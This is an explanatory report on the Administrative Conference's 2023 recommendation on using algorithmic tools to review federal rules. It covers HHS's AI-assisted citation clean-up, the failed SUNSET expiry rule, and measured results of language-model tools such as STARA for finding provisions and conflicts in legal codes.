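# The Administrative Conference's 2023 recommendation on using algorithmic tools to review existing federal rules

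## What does the recommendation cover, and where did it come from?

Recommendation 2023-3 advises United States federal agencies on using software to look for flaws in their own rules. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work and suggests improvements, adopted it in June 2023. The text, ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023), has a preamble and nine numbered paragraphs, which cover the flaws agencies might look for with these tools, how to choose and check the tools, and what to tell the public. The tools include artificial intelligence (AI).

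The rules here are binding requirements that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them. The Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) collects those in force, arranged by title, part and section. To make or repeal a rule, an agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule with its reasons, a process called notice and comment. According to NYU Law (2023), agencies issue thousands of new regulations a year. Old ones stay in the CFR until someone removes them.

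### Why agencies owe their old rules a second look

Retrospective review is an agency's reassessment of its existing rules to decide whether to keep, change or repeal them. Statutes require some of these reviews. Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires an agency to review a rule within ten years of issuing it if the rule has a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small businesses, organizations and governments. Other statutes cover particular rules. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review certain air quality rules every five years (ACUS, *Periodic Retrospective Review*, 2021).

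Presidents since Jimmy Carter have added their own programs. In January 2011, Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13563, directing agencies to consider how best to promote analysis of rules that might be "outmoded, ineffective, insufficient, or excessively burdensome". ACUS kept only one of those four adjectives in its 2023 recommendation.

In *Review of Existing Agency Regulations* (1995), ACUS observed that an agency that has finished a rule usually turns to the next issue on its list, and it urged all agencies to set up a regular process for reviewing existing rules. It also warned that review, properly done, "is not a simple task". ACUS has returned to the subject several times since.

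The record since then is patchy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, studied nine agencies for GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) and counted more than 1,300 completed reviews between 2001 and 2006. So agencies were certainly reviewing. But the reviews that the law required most often changed nothing, and agencies named time and resources as the most critical barriers. (No change is not always a failure. Some reviews confirmed that a rule was working.)

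The American Action Forum, a think tank, gives a harsher account of section 610 in *The Failed Promise of Section 610 Reviews*. The Environmental Protection Agency had listed 388 completed actions affecting small entities since 1998, but had finished or begun section 610 reviews of only 46 rules since 1997. The think tank's comparison is rough, since an action can affect small entities without meeting the statute's threshold. Its explanation for the neglect is more persuasive: agencies decide for themselves which rules meet an undefined threshold, and the statute has no penalty for skipping a review.

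Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, asked officials how they reviewed existing rules. *Artificial Intelligence for Retrospective Regulatory Review*, an essay she wrote with Cade Mallett, reports that the Department of Education did its reviews entirely by hand, a process that one official called "pretty labor intensive". Another interviewee, from among the groups that rules benefit or bind, said that "no one wants to do the work, and it's low priority", and thought AI was perfect for the job for that reason.

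### An agency that can only advise

ACUS has issued hundreds of recommendations since 1968. It has up to 101 members, who meet as the Assembly, usually twice a year, to vote on proposals. ACUS lists a Chair and ten Council members whom the President appoints, up to 50 senior federal officials, and up to 40 academics, practitioners and other experts from outside government. Only the Chair draws a salary. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) announced four more recommendations in February 2026.

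ACUS's advice is not binding, so an agency that ignores Recommendation 2023-3 breaks no law. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Powers and duties of the Conference*, allows ACUS to study administrative procedure and "make recommendations" to agencies, the President, Congress and the Judicial Conference, which is the policy body of the federal courts, but gives it no power to issue orders. According to ACUS's *Recommendations*, the Chair and staff "encourage" agencies to carry out the advice.

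Such advice can still gain some weight when others use it as a standard. In *Bank Regulatory Reviews* (2026), GAO drew on ACUS recommendations, executive orders, and White House guidance to define good retrospective review, then assessed three banking agencies against those criteria. None had documented procedures in place for identifying outdated or unnecessary rules, although two had drafts.

### From a study to a recommendation

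Sharkey proposed the study to ACUS when little was known about whether agencies used algorithms to review existing rules. She held nearly 50 interviews with agency officials, industry stakeholders and others. NYU Law identifies her as the report's sole author. Her first case study was an AI-assisted clean-up of regulations at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Three more covered the Transportation and Defense Departments and a pilot by the General Services Administration (GSA), which supplies shared services and technology to other agencies.

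ACUS members develop recommendations in committee before the Assembly votes on them. The Committee on Regulation met on March 8 and April 12, 2023, according to ACUS's project page for *Using Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023). The committee voted to change the title of its initial draft, "Artificial Intelligence in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules." A margin note in the April 28 draft, ACUS's *Algorithmic Tools in Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2023), records the vote but not the reason for it.

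ACUS defines an algorithmic tool as a "computerized process" that applies "a series of rules or inferences drawn from data" to turn specified inputs into outputs, whether to make decisions or to support the people who make them. A footnote adds that such tools include AI applications but are not limited to them. The definition covers a large language model that reads regulations and comments on them, as well as a simple script that checks whether every section number in the CFR refers to an existing section. Under the old title, an agency might have argued that its software was too simple to count as AI, so the advice on training and disclosure didn't apply to it. That argument is hard to make under the new title.

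Sharkey's final report is dated May 3. The Assembly adopted the recommendation at a plenary session on June 15, along with the three other proposals before it. The text appeared in the Federal Register on July 3 as part of ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2023). The preamble's language about the technology became slightly less enthusiastic between April and June. When discussing new technologies that might help, the April draft introduced algorithmic tools with the words "Most significantly", which the adopted version changed to "Among these".

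### What paragraph 1 asks agencies to look for

The recommendation's first paragraph asks agencies to assess whether algorithmic tools could help them find certain kinds of flawed rules more efficiently, cheaply and accurately than they do now, but it does not tell them to use any. The examples in this table are invented, and the last column shows how much an official would have to find out before acting on what a tool flagged.

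| Flaw | Example | What an official needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Outmoded rule | Applicants must fax a form to an office that closed years ago. | Whether the agency still needs the form, and how people should now send it |
| Redundant rule | Two sections each tell the same clinics to keep the same records for three years. | Whether the two duties really have the same scope and legal basis |
| Typographic error | "Hosptial" for "hospital". | Usually nothing beyond the spelling |
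| Inaccurate cross-reference | A section sends the reader to paragraph (c) for a definition that an amendment moved to (d). | Where the definition now stands |
| Intersecting or overlapping rules or standards | Two agencies set different inspection schedules for the same machine. | What each agency wants from its inspections, and what its statute requires |

Paragraph 1 also covers rules that incorporate standards by reference, meaning rules that make an outside body's technical standard binding by citing it. These rules can become outdated without any sign of it in their wording. For example, a rule may cite the 1998 edition of a fire-safety standard long after the publisher has replaced it.

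NYU Law's announcement of the recommendation quotes a description with a slightly different list, in which the last item is rules that "might benefit from elaboration or clarification". The adopted text lists overlapping rules and standards instead. The difference matters because a search for unclear rules, which paragraph 1 does not mention, would be a much more open-ended job.

### What ACUS left out

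In the preamble, ACUS states that it does not address the use of algorithmic tools for "more complex tasks", such as identifying rules that an agency may need to modify, strengthen or eliminate to better serve statutory goals or reduce regulatory burdens. The April draft contained the same exclusion in the same words.

That is a large omission. ACUS's *Retrospective Review of Agency Rules* (2014) had described retrospective analysis in nearly identical terms. It said agencies should ask whether their rules achieve their purpose or whether they might be "modified, strengthened, or eliminated" to serve statutory goals, cut compliance burdens or deliver more benefit. A separate paragraph described small fixes as simple opportunities that agencies should also take. The 2023 recommendation covers work much closer to those small fixes and leaves out the main task of evaluating whether rules achieve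 their purpose. Of the four adjectives in the 2011 executive order, paragraph 1 keeps only "outmoded", so the recommendation does not cover rules that are ineffective, insufficient or excessively burdensome.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency rulemaking, had gone further in November 2020, when it issued guidance suggesting that AI might help with all four. Sharkey quotes that guidance as part of the trend that led to her study. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to improve retrospective reviews of Federal regulations*, a bill in Congress would similarly have OMB issue guidance on using AI and other technology to identify burdensome regulations as well as obsolete, erroneous and redundant ones.

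ACUS left out the harder tasks because agencies had "only recently begun" to use the tools for retrospective review, the risks and benefits of those tasks were "still unclear", and the tasks might raise additional issues about agency decision making. The preamble also lists general concerns about AI in government, including harmful bias, the secrecy of proprietary systems, and the displacement of human judgment. The recommendation gives no advice on using a model to rank rules by burden, for example, but does not prohibit it. This gap is a little awkward because the safeguards in the later paragraphs apply to the low-stakes work and do not clearly cover the uses that worried ACUS more.

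The line between what the recommendation covers and what it excludes is also less clear than the preamble suggests. Paragraph 1 refers to tools that "identify" outmoded rules, and the excluded task is "identifying" rules that may need to change. Since both involve identifying rules, ACUS can't simply have let software identify candidates and left the decisions to people. The distinction must depend on why a tool flags a rule.

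A misspelling or a dead cross-reference can be identified from the text of a rule, and there is little to argue over. Whether a rule is outmoded depends on facts outside the text. In 2014 ACUS wrote of regulations that had become outmoded "in light of changed circumstances", and Section 610 likewise lists changes in technology and economic conditions, together with overlap and duplication, among the factors an agency must consider when it decides whether to keep, amend or rescind a rule. Age and duplication are therefore evidence for a judgment, of a kind that Recommendation 2023-3 leaves out of its scope. Removing duplicates also carries a risk, because two duties in identical words may rest on different statutes. An agency that deletes one could lose the requirement altogether if the other later lapses.

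Most of the distinction holds if paragraph 1 is read more narrowly. On that reading, a tool searches for signs that a rule deserves a look, such as a mention of an abolished office, a passage that repeats another word for word, or a section that nobody has edited for decades. Officials whom Sharkey interviewed proposed something like the last of these checks. A person then decides whether the rule is outmoded or merely old. The phrase "more complex tasks" suggests that ACUS had such simple checks in mind, and in paragraph 3 it asks decision makers to assess a tool's output carefully before relying on it. But ACUS does not define "outmoded" or "redundant", and paragraph 1 does not require the narrow reading. An agency with a deregulatory program could therefore use a tool to sort many rules into those two categories.

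The adopted text does not name HHS, although it is the obvious agency to test this on. The text names only two agencies. ACUS asks GSA to keep exploring such tools and share what it learns, and it asks OMB for guidance. The HHS example can be found only through a footnote to Sharkey's study. HHS called its 2019 pilot "AI for Deregulation", which suggests the kind of work ACUS set aside, but the rule that eventually came out of the department's clean-up mostly corrected citations and spelling.

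## How did HHS use AI to clean up its regulations?

In 2019 HHS had the consulting firm Deloitte run text-analysis software over its regulations, and in November 2020 it used the results to issue a rule correcting nearly 100 citations. It also cited the analysis to argue for a much broader rule, under which most HHS regulations would expire unless the department reviewed them. That rule never took effect.

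### The 2019 pilot

HHS has roughly 18,000 regulations, counting each CFR section as one. The department had mostly reviewed them by asking experts to reread the sections they knew. In the pilot, HHS tried natural language processing (NLP), which uses computers to analyze ordinary text.

HHS did not name the software, RegExplorer, until January 2021, in *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely*, known as the SUNSET rule. The tool is proprietary, but HHS listed some of its methods. It searches by keyword, and staff refine the searches over several rounds. It also extracts every citation and maps what each section cites. A clustering algorithm groups sections by features such as sub-agency, wording and format, and another method finds similar sections.

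According to GovCIO Media's *EHR Interoperability and Emerging Tech in Focus at HHS*, Eric Hargan, then deputy secretary of HHS, told a technology forum about "some really initial scrubs" for outmoded words such as "telegram", and a search for cross-references that no longer worked. Some of this work, such as finding "telegram", was simple enough for a word processor, and the gain came from covering so much text at once.

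HHS explained in its final rule of November 16, 2020, *Regulatory Clean Up Initiative*, that the software only highlighted "candidate" provisions that might be outmoded. The department's subject-matter experts then checked the findings, and HHS wrote the corrections.

### Why HHS put the fixes into one rule

An agency must issue a rule even to correct one wrong number in the CFR. Officials have to draft the amendment, justify it, address several statutes and executive orders, and publish the result. Few will do all that for a single broken cross-reference. HHS added that the difficulty of making small fixes may discourage agencies from looking for them.

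So the department bundled the corrections into one clean-up rule, which amended 46 parts of the CFR across five titles. The rule covered subjects as different as cheese standards and Medicare payments, with one set of legal findings for the whole package. The software had made errors easier to find, but without the bundling, HHS might have had no practical way to fix them all.

HHS also skipped notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute that governs federal rulemaking, lets an agency do so for "good cause", for instance when comment is unnecessary. HHS reasoned that comment was unnecessary because the corrections had no substantive effect.

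That choice limited what the rule could contain. The 2019 analysis had also found more than 50 requirements to submit paper documents in triplicate or quadruplicate. Dropping such a requirement changes what a company or hospital must do, so it would be hard to call the change non-substantive. The rule's corrections include none of those requirements. The clean-up dealt with the errors that were legally easiest to fix, which are not necessarily the ones that take up most of people's time.

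### Finding an error and fixing it

Two corrections show why finding an error and repairing it are separate jobs.

The first is in 21 CFR 1.24, part of the food-labeling rules. Two of its paragraphs cited section 101.105, but a technical amendment in 2016 had renumbered that section as 101.7. A simple script that looks for section numbers that no longer exist can catch this. The repair is almost as mechanical, because someone can find the new number in the 2016 amendment and swap it in.

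The second, 42 CFR 422.304(f), concerns Medicare Advantage, the private-plan version of Medicare. It cited section 495.220, which does not exist, so the same check would flag it. But renumbering did not cause this error. Section 495.220 did not exist when HHS adopted the paragraph in July 2010 either, and there was no old section to match to a current one.

In the 2010 rulemaking, HHS had explained that paragraph (f) would point readers to the rules in subpart C of part 495 on incentive payments to Medicare Advantage organizations for electronic health records. Section 495.204 covers those payments, so HHS substituted that number. Choosing it required someone to work out what the drafters meant, which a list of valid section numbers could not show.

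Other corrections called for judgment too:

- **One section had become nine.** A Medicare provision cited section 413.86(d) after HHS had divided section 413.86 into nine new ones. HHS had to pick the one that matched the provision's purpose.
- **The cited section had no successor.** The standard for cheddar cheese said that low-sodium cheddar was subject to a section revoked in 1996. HHS deleted the sentence.
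- **The cited agency had changed.** Several health programs used poverty guidelines from the Community Services Administration, at a CFR section that no longer exists. HHS substituted its own guidelines, which a statute requires it to update.

The last of these changes looks sound, but the guidelines help determine whom a program treats as poor, so describing it as correcting an incorrect citation makes it sound more clerical than it is.

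People can also introduce errors while making repairs. One Medicaid cross-reference was correct in 2008, but a 2009 amendment changed it to the wrong section number. In the clean-up rule itself, HHS cited § 423.858 instead of § 422.858 when explaining one correction, and it had to publish *Regulatory Clean Up Initiative; Correction* (2020) that December. The error was only in the explanation and did not affect the CFR.

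### Nearly 300 broken citations, nearly 100 corrections

HHS said the clean-up rule corrected nearly 100 citations, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Tool Will Examine Health Rules for Errors, Inconsistencies* (2020). In the March 2019 analysis, nearly 300 citations were broken, meaning they referred to CFR sections that no longer exist. It is unclear what happened to the other 200 or so.

In the clean-up rule, the department explains the gap only by describing the revisions as "a portion of the results". Other rules may have fixed some citations in the 20 months between the analysis and the clean-up. The experts may have rejected some of the tool's findings, or set aside repairs that raised policy questions. The two figures may also count different things, since one correction can replace several references.

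The overlap could be smaller than 100, because some of the corrections updated references to the Maryland criminal code and to federal statutes. Those laws are outside the CFR, so references to them do not fit the definition used to count the 300.

When HHS (2022) withdrew the SUNSET rule, it said the clean-up had "successfully addressed" the broken links and typographical errors that the analysis had found. This seems to conflict with the earlier description of the corrections as covering a portion of the results. The statement could still be true if other rules had fixed the rest, but HHS did not reconcile the numbers.

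HHS also gave no error rate for the tool, either in the clean-up rule or in its later description of RegExplorer. An agency thinking of buying such software would want two figures: the share of flagged provisions that turned out to be real errors, and the share of real errors that the tool missed. The first requires a count of the flags that experts accepted and rejected. The second requires someone to read a sample of regulations without the tool's help. Without these figures, 100 corrections from 300 flags could mean that two-thirds of the flags were false alarms, or that nearly all were right and HHS fixed the others elsewhere.

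It is also unclear how much text the pilot covered. Hargan spoke of putting "all of our regulations" through the software, but Medmarc's *HHS Proposes Decennial Review of Regulations*, an insurer's summary of HHS announcements, describes a pilot on a limited section of the department's part of the CFR. The two accounts may refer to different stages of the work. If the figures came from the smaller sample, the department had more broken citations than it reported.

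### From broken citations to expiring rules

On November 4, 2020, twelve days before the clean-up rule appeared, HHS proposed that its regulations expire unless it reviewed them. The Washington Times (2020) quoted Brian Harrison, the department's chief of staff, calling the plan "basically the biggest regulatory reform effort" in HHS's history. The proposal, HHS's *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2020), gave the department about two years to deal with most of its older rules. After objections, HHS extended the deadline to five years in the final version, which it published on January 19, 2021, the day before the administration left office.

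Under the final rule, HHS would first assess whether a regulation met the small-entity test in section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act. If it did, HHS would have to review it in full. If HHS missed the deadline, the regulation would expire, subject to certain exceptions and a single extension of up to a year. HHS would have to repeat the assessment every ten years.

HHS cited the 2019 analysis as evidence that many rules needed this attention. Besides the broken citations and the requirements for multiple copies, the analysis found that 85% of the department's regulations created before 1990 had never been edited. It also found 114 CFR parts with no regulatory entity listed, 17 of them possibly misplaced.

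Others repeated these findings less accurately. The Regulatory Review's *Robots Reviewing Agency Rules* (2021) omitted the 85% figure and reported that HHS's pre-1990 regulations had never been edited. It also described the requirements for paper copies as overlapping obligations on hospitals and healthcare providers, which would be a far more serious finding.

HHS planned for people, not AI, to do the reviews. The department acknowledged that software could detect whether anyone had amended a regulation in 30 years but could not "at this time easily determine" whether it met the section 610 criteria.

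HHS strengthened its case for expiry dates by citing the limited results of earlier presidents' review orders as well as the AI findings. After Obama's 2011 order, HHS planned 83 retrospective analyses in 2012 and had completed 33 by the end of August 2013. Over roughly the same period, from the date of the order, it issued 247 new rules. The 2019 consultant's report found that the department treated good-governance tasks as "rainy day activities". HHS concluded that it would keep putting reviews off unless delay had consequences.

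HHS also argued that agencies are poor at predicting what their rules will do. In 2005, OMB compared forecasts for 47 rules with later estimates, and counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate was within 25 percent of it. Only 11 of the forecast benefit-cost ratios were accurate by that standard. States had also tried putting expiry dates on rules, and one report that HHS cited found that these sunset provisions had led, on average, to the repeal of 20 to 30 percent of existing regulations and changes to another 40 percent.

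The department insisted that it did not intend to let rules lapse, and that the threat was meant to ensure the reviews happened. This is a reasonable way to motivate an agency, but it works only if the agency has enough staff to meet the deadlines.

### What does a rule's age prove?

HHS received more than 500 written comments on the proposal, almost all of them against it. Santa Clara County in California and several other plaintiffs sued in March 2021. HHS, by then under the Biden administration, postponed the rule twice and withdrew it in May 2022.

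Much of HHS's explanation for the withdrawal concerned workload. About 12,400 of the 18,000 sections were more than ten years old and would have come due for assessment in the first five years. The original estimate was three to ten hours per assessment, but HHS now put it at 40 to 100 and warned that the work would pull staff away from public health. It also concluded that letting rules expire without considering the merits of each would violate the APA.

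The department then addressed the AI findings, arguing that officials had not necessarily neglected a rule just because they had not edited it. They may have reviewed it and found that it worked, and section 610 allows rules to be "continued without change". HHS gave the example of food standards that had stayed the same for years because industry relied on them.

It also denied that broken links or typographical errors indicate whether the underlying policy is outdated. A clinic can follow a sensible safety rule even if one of the rule's cross-references is wrong. A wrong number should be corrected, and letting the whole regulation expire because of it would be far out of proportion.

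HHS's other objection was legal. The SUNSET rule was meant to improve compliance with section 610, but the software had not identified which regulations section 610 covers. By the rule's own estimate, only 15% of HHS regulations had a large enough effect on small entities to be covered. HHS noted that possibly none of the flagged regulations were in that group. That is not very likely, since the analysis had flagged 85% of the regulations written before 1990, but HHS was right that nobody had checked whether section 610 covered them.

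The 2022 argument about the meaning of age is the better one, but it does not show that the old rules were fine. Some commenters complained that HHS had offered no evidence that unedited rules were working as intended. The department responded with examples and a list of its review processes, but did not say how many of those rules it had reviewed. The 85% figure is consistent with either neglect or satisfaction, which can't be distinguished from the edit history alone. A record of when officials last examined each rule and what they decided would help.

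The figure may also be biased. If the software looked only at the current CFR, it would have missed old rules that HHS had since repealed or replaced, and a high share of the rules left would be ones nobody had changed.

The triplicate requirements are better evidence of outdated policy, because having to submit four paper copies is itself a burden. HHS replied that the Food and Drug Administration had already replaced paper and multiple copies with a single electronic submission for certain medical device applications. That solves part of the problem, but HHS did not say how many of the 50-odd requirements remained.

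### Is HHS a good model?

In October 2020, before HHS issued its clean-up rule, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) encouraged all agencies to use AI to update their regulations. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, listed the Transportation, Agriculture, Labor and Interior Departments among those taking part.

HHS handled corrections in a way worth copying. Experts checked what the software found, and the changes were modest. For most changes, the department gave the old reference, the new one and the reason, and where a section had moved, it often gave the Federal Register page too, so readers can check much of the work without knowing anything about the software.

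The expert check is harder to judge because HHS did not say how many people took part, how long they spent on each candidate or how often they disagreed with the tool. These details matter because agencies can cite human review as a reason not to disclose more about their software. Sharkey (2021) criticizes this practice in *AI for Retrospective Review*.

HHS did worse on disclosure. The public had no chance to comment on the corrections before they were final, and HHS did not name RegExplorer until January 2021. Sharkey and Mallett slightly overstate the problem when they write that the public learned of the tool and its use only when HHS issued the clean-up rule. SWFI's *U.S Federal Agencies to use AI to Eliminate Outdated Pages of Regulations* (2020), a web post about the White House announcement, mentioned the HHS pilot on October 18, and HHS published findings from the analysis with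 its proposal on November 4.

Commenters on the SUNSET proposal asked for the method, the algorithm and the code, but HHS gave them only the short list of techniques. They also complained that HHS had redacted all but 25 of the 170 pages of Deloitte's report. HHS replied that the redacted material was privileged, confidential or irrelevant, and did not concern the machine-learning analysis. It said it had not told the public about the project earlier because the project began as an internal assessment.

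This secrecy matters little for a broken cross-reference, since anyone can look up the section. It is a bigger problem for the 85% figure, which HHS used to support expiry dates for thousands of rules. Readers needed to know what counted as an edit and which regulations the tool had examined.

The project's purpose also made some people suspicious. HHS had called it "AI for Deregulation", and its most ambitious use was to justify the SUNSET rule. Two skeptics Sharkey interviewed said the Trump administration's use of AI may have "poisoned the well" for other agencies, according to Fox News. One added that the administration had used retrospective review "as a smokescreen for partisan objectives".

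Their complaint is understandable, but it is weak evidence of lasting damage. They were two of only seven representatives of outside groups who agreed to an interview, and most of the others supported exploring the technology, at least cautiously. Sharkey also spoke to officials at eight agencies beyond her case studies, and those at seven were open to using AI in their own reviews.

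## What can these tools find, and where do they fail?

A simple script can find dead citations, and recent language models are good at listing every provision of a given kind. Both are weaker at finding conflicting rules. The best system measured missed more than a third of known conflicts and raised many false alarms. Whether a rule is obsolete or too burdensome depends on facts and values outside its text.

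### From a dead citation to an excessive burden

Two people who look up a dead citation in the current CFR will agree that the section isn't there.

Conflicts need more interpretation. In *Policy Central*, Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026) describe software that compares sections of police manuals, and they define a conflict as two requirements that nobody can satisfy together. One of their examples is a section requiring a two-hour refresher course every year and another requiring a four-hour one. An officer who took both courses would comply with both sections, so they conflict only if the reader assumes they mean the same course. Duplicates raise a similar problem, since a reader must decide whether deleting one would lose anything.

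Obsolete rules are even harder for these tools to find. "A regulation might be old, but is it obsolete?" Sharkey asked in her report to ACUS, which Fox News quoted. She said that whether a rule is unclear or overly burdensome is "arguably completely subjective".

Part of a rule's burden can be measured, such as the hours a form takes. Whether the burden is excessive depends on what the rule achieves and how much people value that, so counting requirements isn't enough to decide. Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management, in its *End of Administration Report* (2026), counted 335,511 requirements in the state's regulations, meaning anything a regulated party "shall" or "must" do or not do. Nearly half were in the building and fire rules, and the state's housing department judged 98.5% of those critical to public health, safety and welfare.

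So even the redundant and overlapping rules on ACUS's list call for some judgment.

### Three case studies from before the current models

Besides HHS, Sharkey studied the Transportation Department, the Defense Department and a joint pilot by GSA and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs Medicare.

The Transportation Department reviews all its regulations on a ten-year cycle. Its RegData Dashboard estimates the burden they impose, using QuantGov, an open-source platform from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. The department drafts rules in a fixed format that identifies, for example, who must comply and who enforces the rule. Sharkey explains that this format lets experts encode a rule's content for a computer fairly cheaply, without NLP. Her essay with Mallett does not say how many flawed rules the dashboard found, so the case is better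 evidence for careful drafting than for the dashboard's accuracy.

The Defense Department had a different problem, with policies scattered across many offices and networks. Between 2018 and 2022, it built a search engine called GAMECHANGER, according to Brookings' *GAMECHANGER*. The tool puts the documents in one searchable store. According to a Department of Defense (2024) information sheet, it also returns existing documents that resemble a draft, so the writer can look for conflicts and repetition before adding another policy.

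One official told Sharkey that GAMECHANGER had cut the time to answer policy questions "from months to seconds" and saved almost $11 million a year. Her essay does not explain how the savings were calculated. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, has since claimed more modestly that research time often fell from months to hours. Either would be a large gain, but the time is saved in finding documents, many of them internal policies rather than public rules, and an official still has to read them to find a flaw.

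The GSA pilot came closest to testing whether software could find contradictions in rules. Over three months, two Dutch organizations applied their tools to CMS rules on subsidies for portable oxygen systems. CMS staff already knew of inconsistencies in those rules, and the tools found the contradictions staff expected.

This test measures recall, the share of real flaws that a tool finds, but only for flaws someone had already noticed. Suppose staff knew of five contradictions, and the tool flagged all five along with 95 harmless passages. Its recall on the known contradictions would be perfect, but its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be 5%. If the rules contained ten more contradictions that nobody had noticed, the test could not show whether the tool would find them.

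CMS remained interested in such tools. According to ExecutiveGov, GSA has since asked vendors for a commercial AI platform to support "regulatory streamlining", with CMS as the sponsoring customer. GovForum's *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid (CMS) Proposal Request* (2025) listed the request in December 2025.

### What did agencies hope for, and what held them back?

ACUS hoped that algorithmic tools would cut costs, make decisions more consistent, and catch problems that agencies might otherwise miss. In the NYU Law interview *Better Government Through AI?*, Sharkey said the main advantage was saving labor. She also thought the results could help officials find areas with too little regulation as well as areas with too much.

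Sharkey saw data as the main obstacle. The tools needed text that computers could process, and preparing it could make start-up costs "prohibitive" for a single agency. ACUS also cited the costs of training, specialist staff, maintenance and oversight. Even the agencies that told Sharkey they were open to using AI did not think building a tool in-house was realistic. She proposed that well-resourced agencies develop tools and share them.

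All but one of the outside representatives she interviewed came from groups that benefit from regulation. Most worried chiefly about whether they could trust the tools and understand their results. The two skeptics argued that regulatory text depends so heavily on context that it would be "nearly impossible to write an all-encompassing algorithm" that accurately flagged rules for review. They also doubted that AI could replace an agency's experience.

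A rough first sort is useful when the alternative is no review at all, so the enthusiast who called AI perfect for work that "no one wants to do" also had a point. But someone has to check what the software flags, and checking a long list of possible errors may be no more popular than reviewing the rules.

### Language models can list provisions well

Sharkey's case studies predate the current language models. The strongest measured results since then are for the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which Stanford University researchers built to find every provision in a legal code that fits a description.

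STARA splits a code into small passages and attaches the headings, definitions and opening phrases that each one needs to make sense. A keyword filter usually narrows the list. A language model then reads each remaining passage and decides whether it fits. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, tested the system against three lists that people had compiled:

| Search | Items on the existing list | Recall | Precision | New items found |
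|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that Congress requires | 1,449 | 99.5% | 96% | 5,365 |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 99.8% | 98% | 514 |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 100% | 94% | 33 |

The new items are especially useful because they answer the question that the oxygen pilot left open. The researchers measured precision by checking only 50 randomly chosen results from each search by hand. For the reports, 96% precision would mean about 270 false results among the 6,814 sections that STARA found, but so small a sample cannot rule out a figure closer to 900. Recall is also uncertain because the people who compiled the older lists used keywords too, so they and STARA may have missed some of the same provisions.

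Preparing the text greatly improved precision. In a search for federal crimes, a language model given only the raw text and basic instructions reached 58% precision, compared with 98% for the full system. Recall was about 99% for both. Without the added context, the model mistook civil penalties and disciplinary measures for crimes.

Accuracy fell when the questions required more interpretation. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance laws in the fifty states and compared the answers with a survey by Labor Department lawyers. STARA was right 83% of the time. Two commercial products, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI, scored 64% and 58%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%.

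Some of STARA's apparent errors were omissions by the lawyers, who had missed self-employment assistance programs, or laws authorizing them, in five states. After corrections, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%, with 94% precision and 89% recall. The researchers, some of whom had helped build STARA, corrected only its results, so the 92% is not comparable with the commercial tools' scores.

Both studies used statutes or local laws rather than the CFR. Federal regulations also have nested paragraphs, definitions and cross-references, so the method would probably work on them, but an agency should test it on its own rules first.

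### Conflicts are much harder to find

STARA processes passages one at a time. To find a conflict, a system has to compare two passages that may be hundreds of pages apart.

Baker and colleagues measured how much harder that is. They built a test from 302 pairs of sections in one police department's policies, including 26 conflicts and 57 duplicates. When their more thorough system received both halves of a pair, it recognized 88.5% of the conflicts. When it had to find the pair itself, it caught 61.5%. For duplicates, recall fell from 84% to 56%. (Of the 57 duplicates, 33 were identical character for character, so a simple search for repeated text could in principle have caught one more than the AI system's 32.)

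A version that makes fewer comparisons, checking each passage only against the most similar ones, caught an estimated 42% of conflicts. It can miss conflicts because contradictory rules need not resemble each other. For example, one section barred narcotics officers from ever wearing a uniform off duty, while another required a uniform on extra-duty jobs. Neither section was among the other's 20 closest matches. A writer who relies on the similar documents GAMECHANGER finds could miss a conflict in the same way.

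False alarms are the other problem. Even with the pairs supplied, only 23 of the 57 conflicts that the thorough system reported were real, a precision of 40%. Real policy libraries contain a smaller share of conflicts than the test did. Baker and colleagues calculate that if conflicts were ten times rarer, precision would fall to about 6%, or roughly 15 false alarms for each real conflict. They accept low precision because a reviewer can quickly dismiss a false alarm but never sees a missed conflict. That is reasonable for someone revising one document, but it would be harder to defend for a department like HHS, with 18,000 sections to check.

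These figures may overstate the system's performance, since the developers tuned it on the same 302 pairs and chose only pairs that shared some terms. The labels are also provisional because AI models proposed and challenged them, and people checked only the disputed ones.

A stronger model may not solve the problem by itself. Baker and colleagues tried eight models in the cheaper version, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and overall recall stayed between 46% and 57% because the search often failed to pass the right pair to the model.

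The choice of model and instructions can change which conflicts turn up. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared combinations of models and prompts on contradictions within privacy policies. The average combination reported about 31, but no verified contradiction appeared in every combination's results. This undercuts the hope that software would make reviews more consistent. An agency could run several models and combine their results, but it would then have more flagged conflicts to check.

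### Who decides what is obsolete?

None of these tests measured whether a model can tell an obsolete rule from an old one that still works. One of the reports on STARA's list shows why that is difficult. A statute still requires the Federal Reserve to report every year on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins. Nothing in the statute's wording indicates that the government stopped producing those coins for circulation in 2012, or that the Federal Reserve has since recommended ending the requirement.

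San Francisco used STARA to search its laws and left officials to judge the results. In about 16 million words of text, STARA found requirements for 528 reports. The City Attorney's Office then asked departments which ones were obsolete or could be simpler. The result was a 351-page proposal to delete or merge 36% of the requirements that the city could amend, according to *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025). One was for a report on newspaper racks every two years. City Attorney David Chiu said that without STARA it was "likely a project we would never have undertaken".

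In 2025 Virginia gave AI a larger role in judging rules, using it to look for overlapping rules, conflicts with statutes, and regulations with high costs and low benefits. Officials can check some of these findings fairly easily, for example by comparing a $200 fee in a regulation with the $100 fee the statute authorizes.

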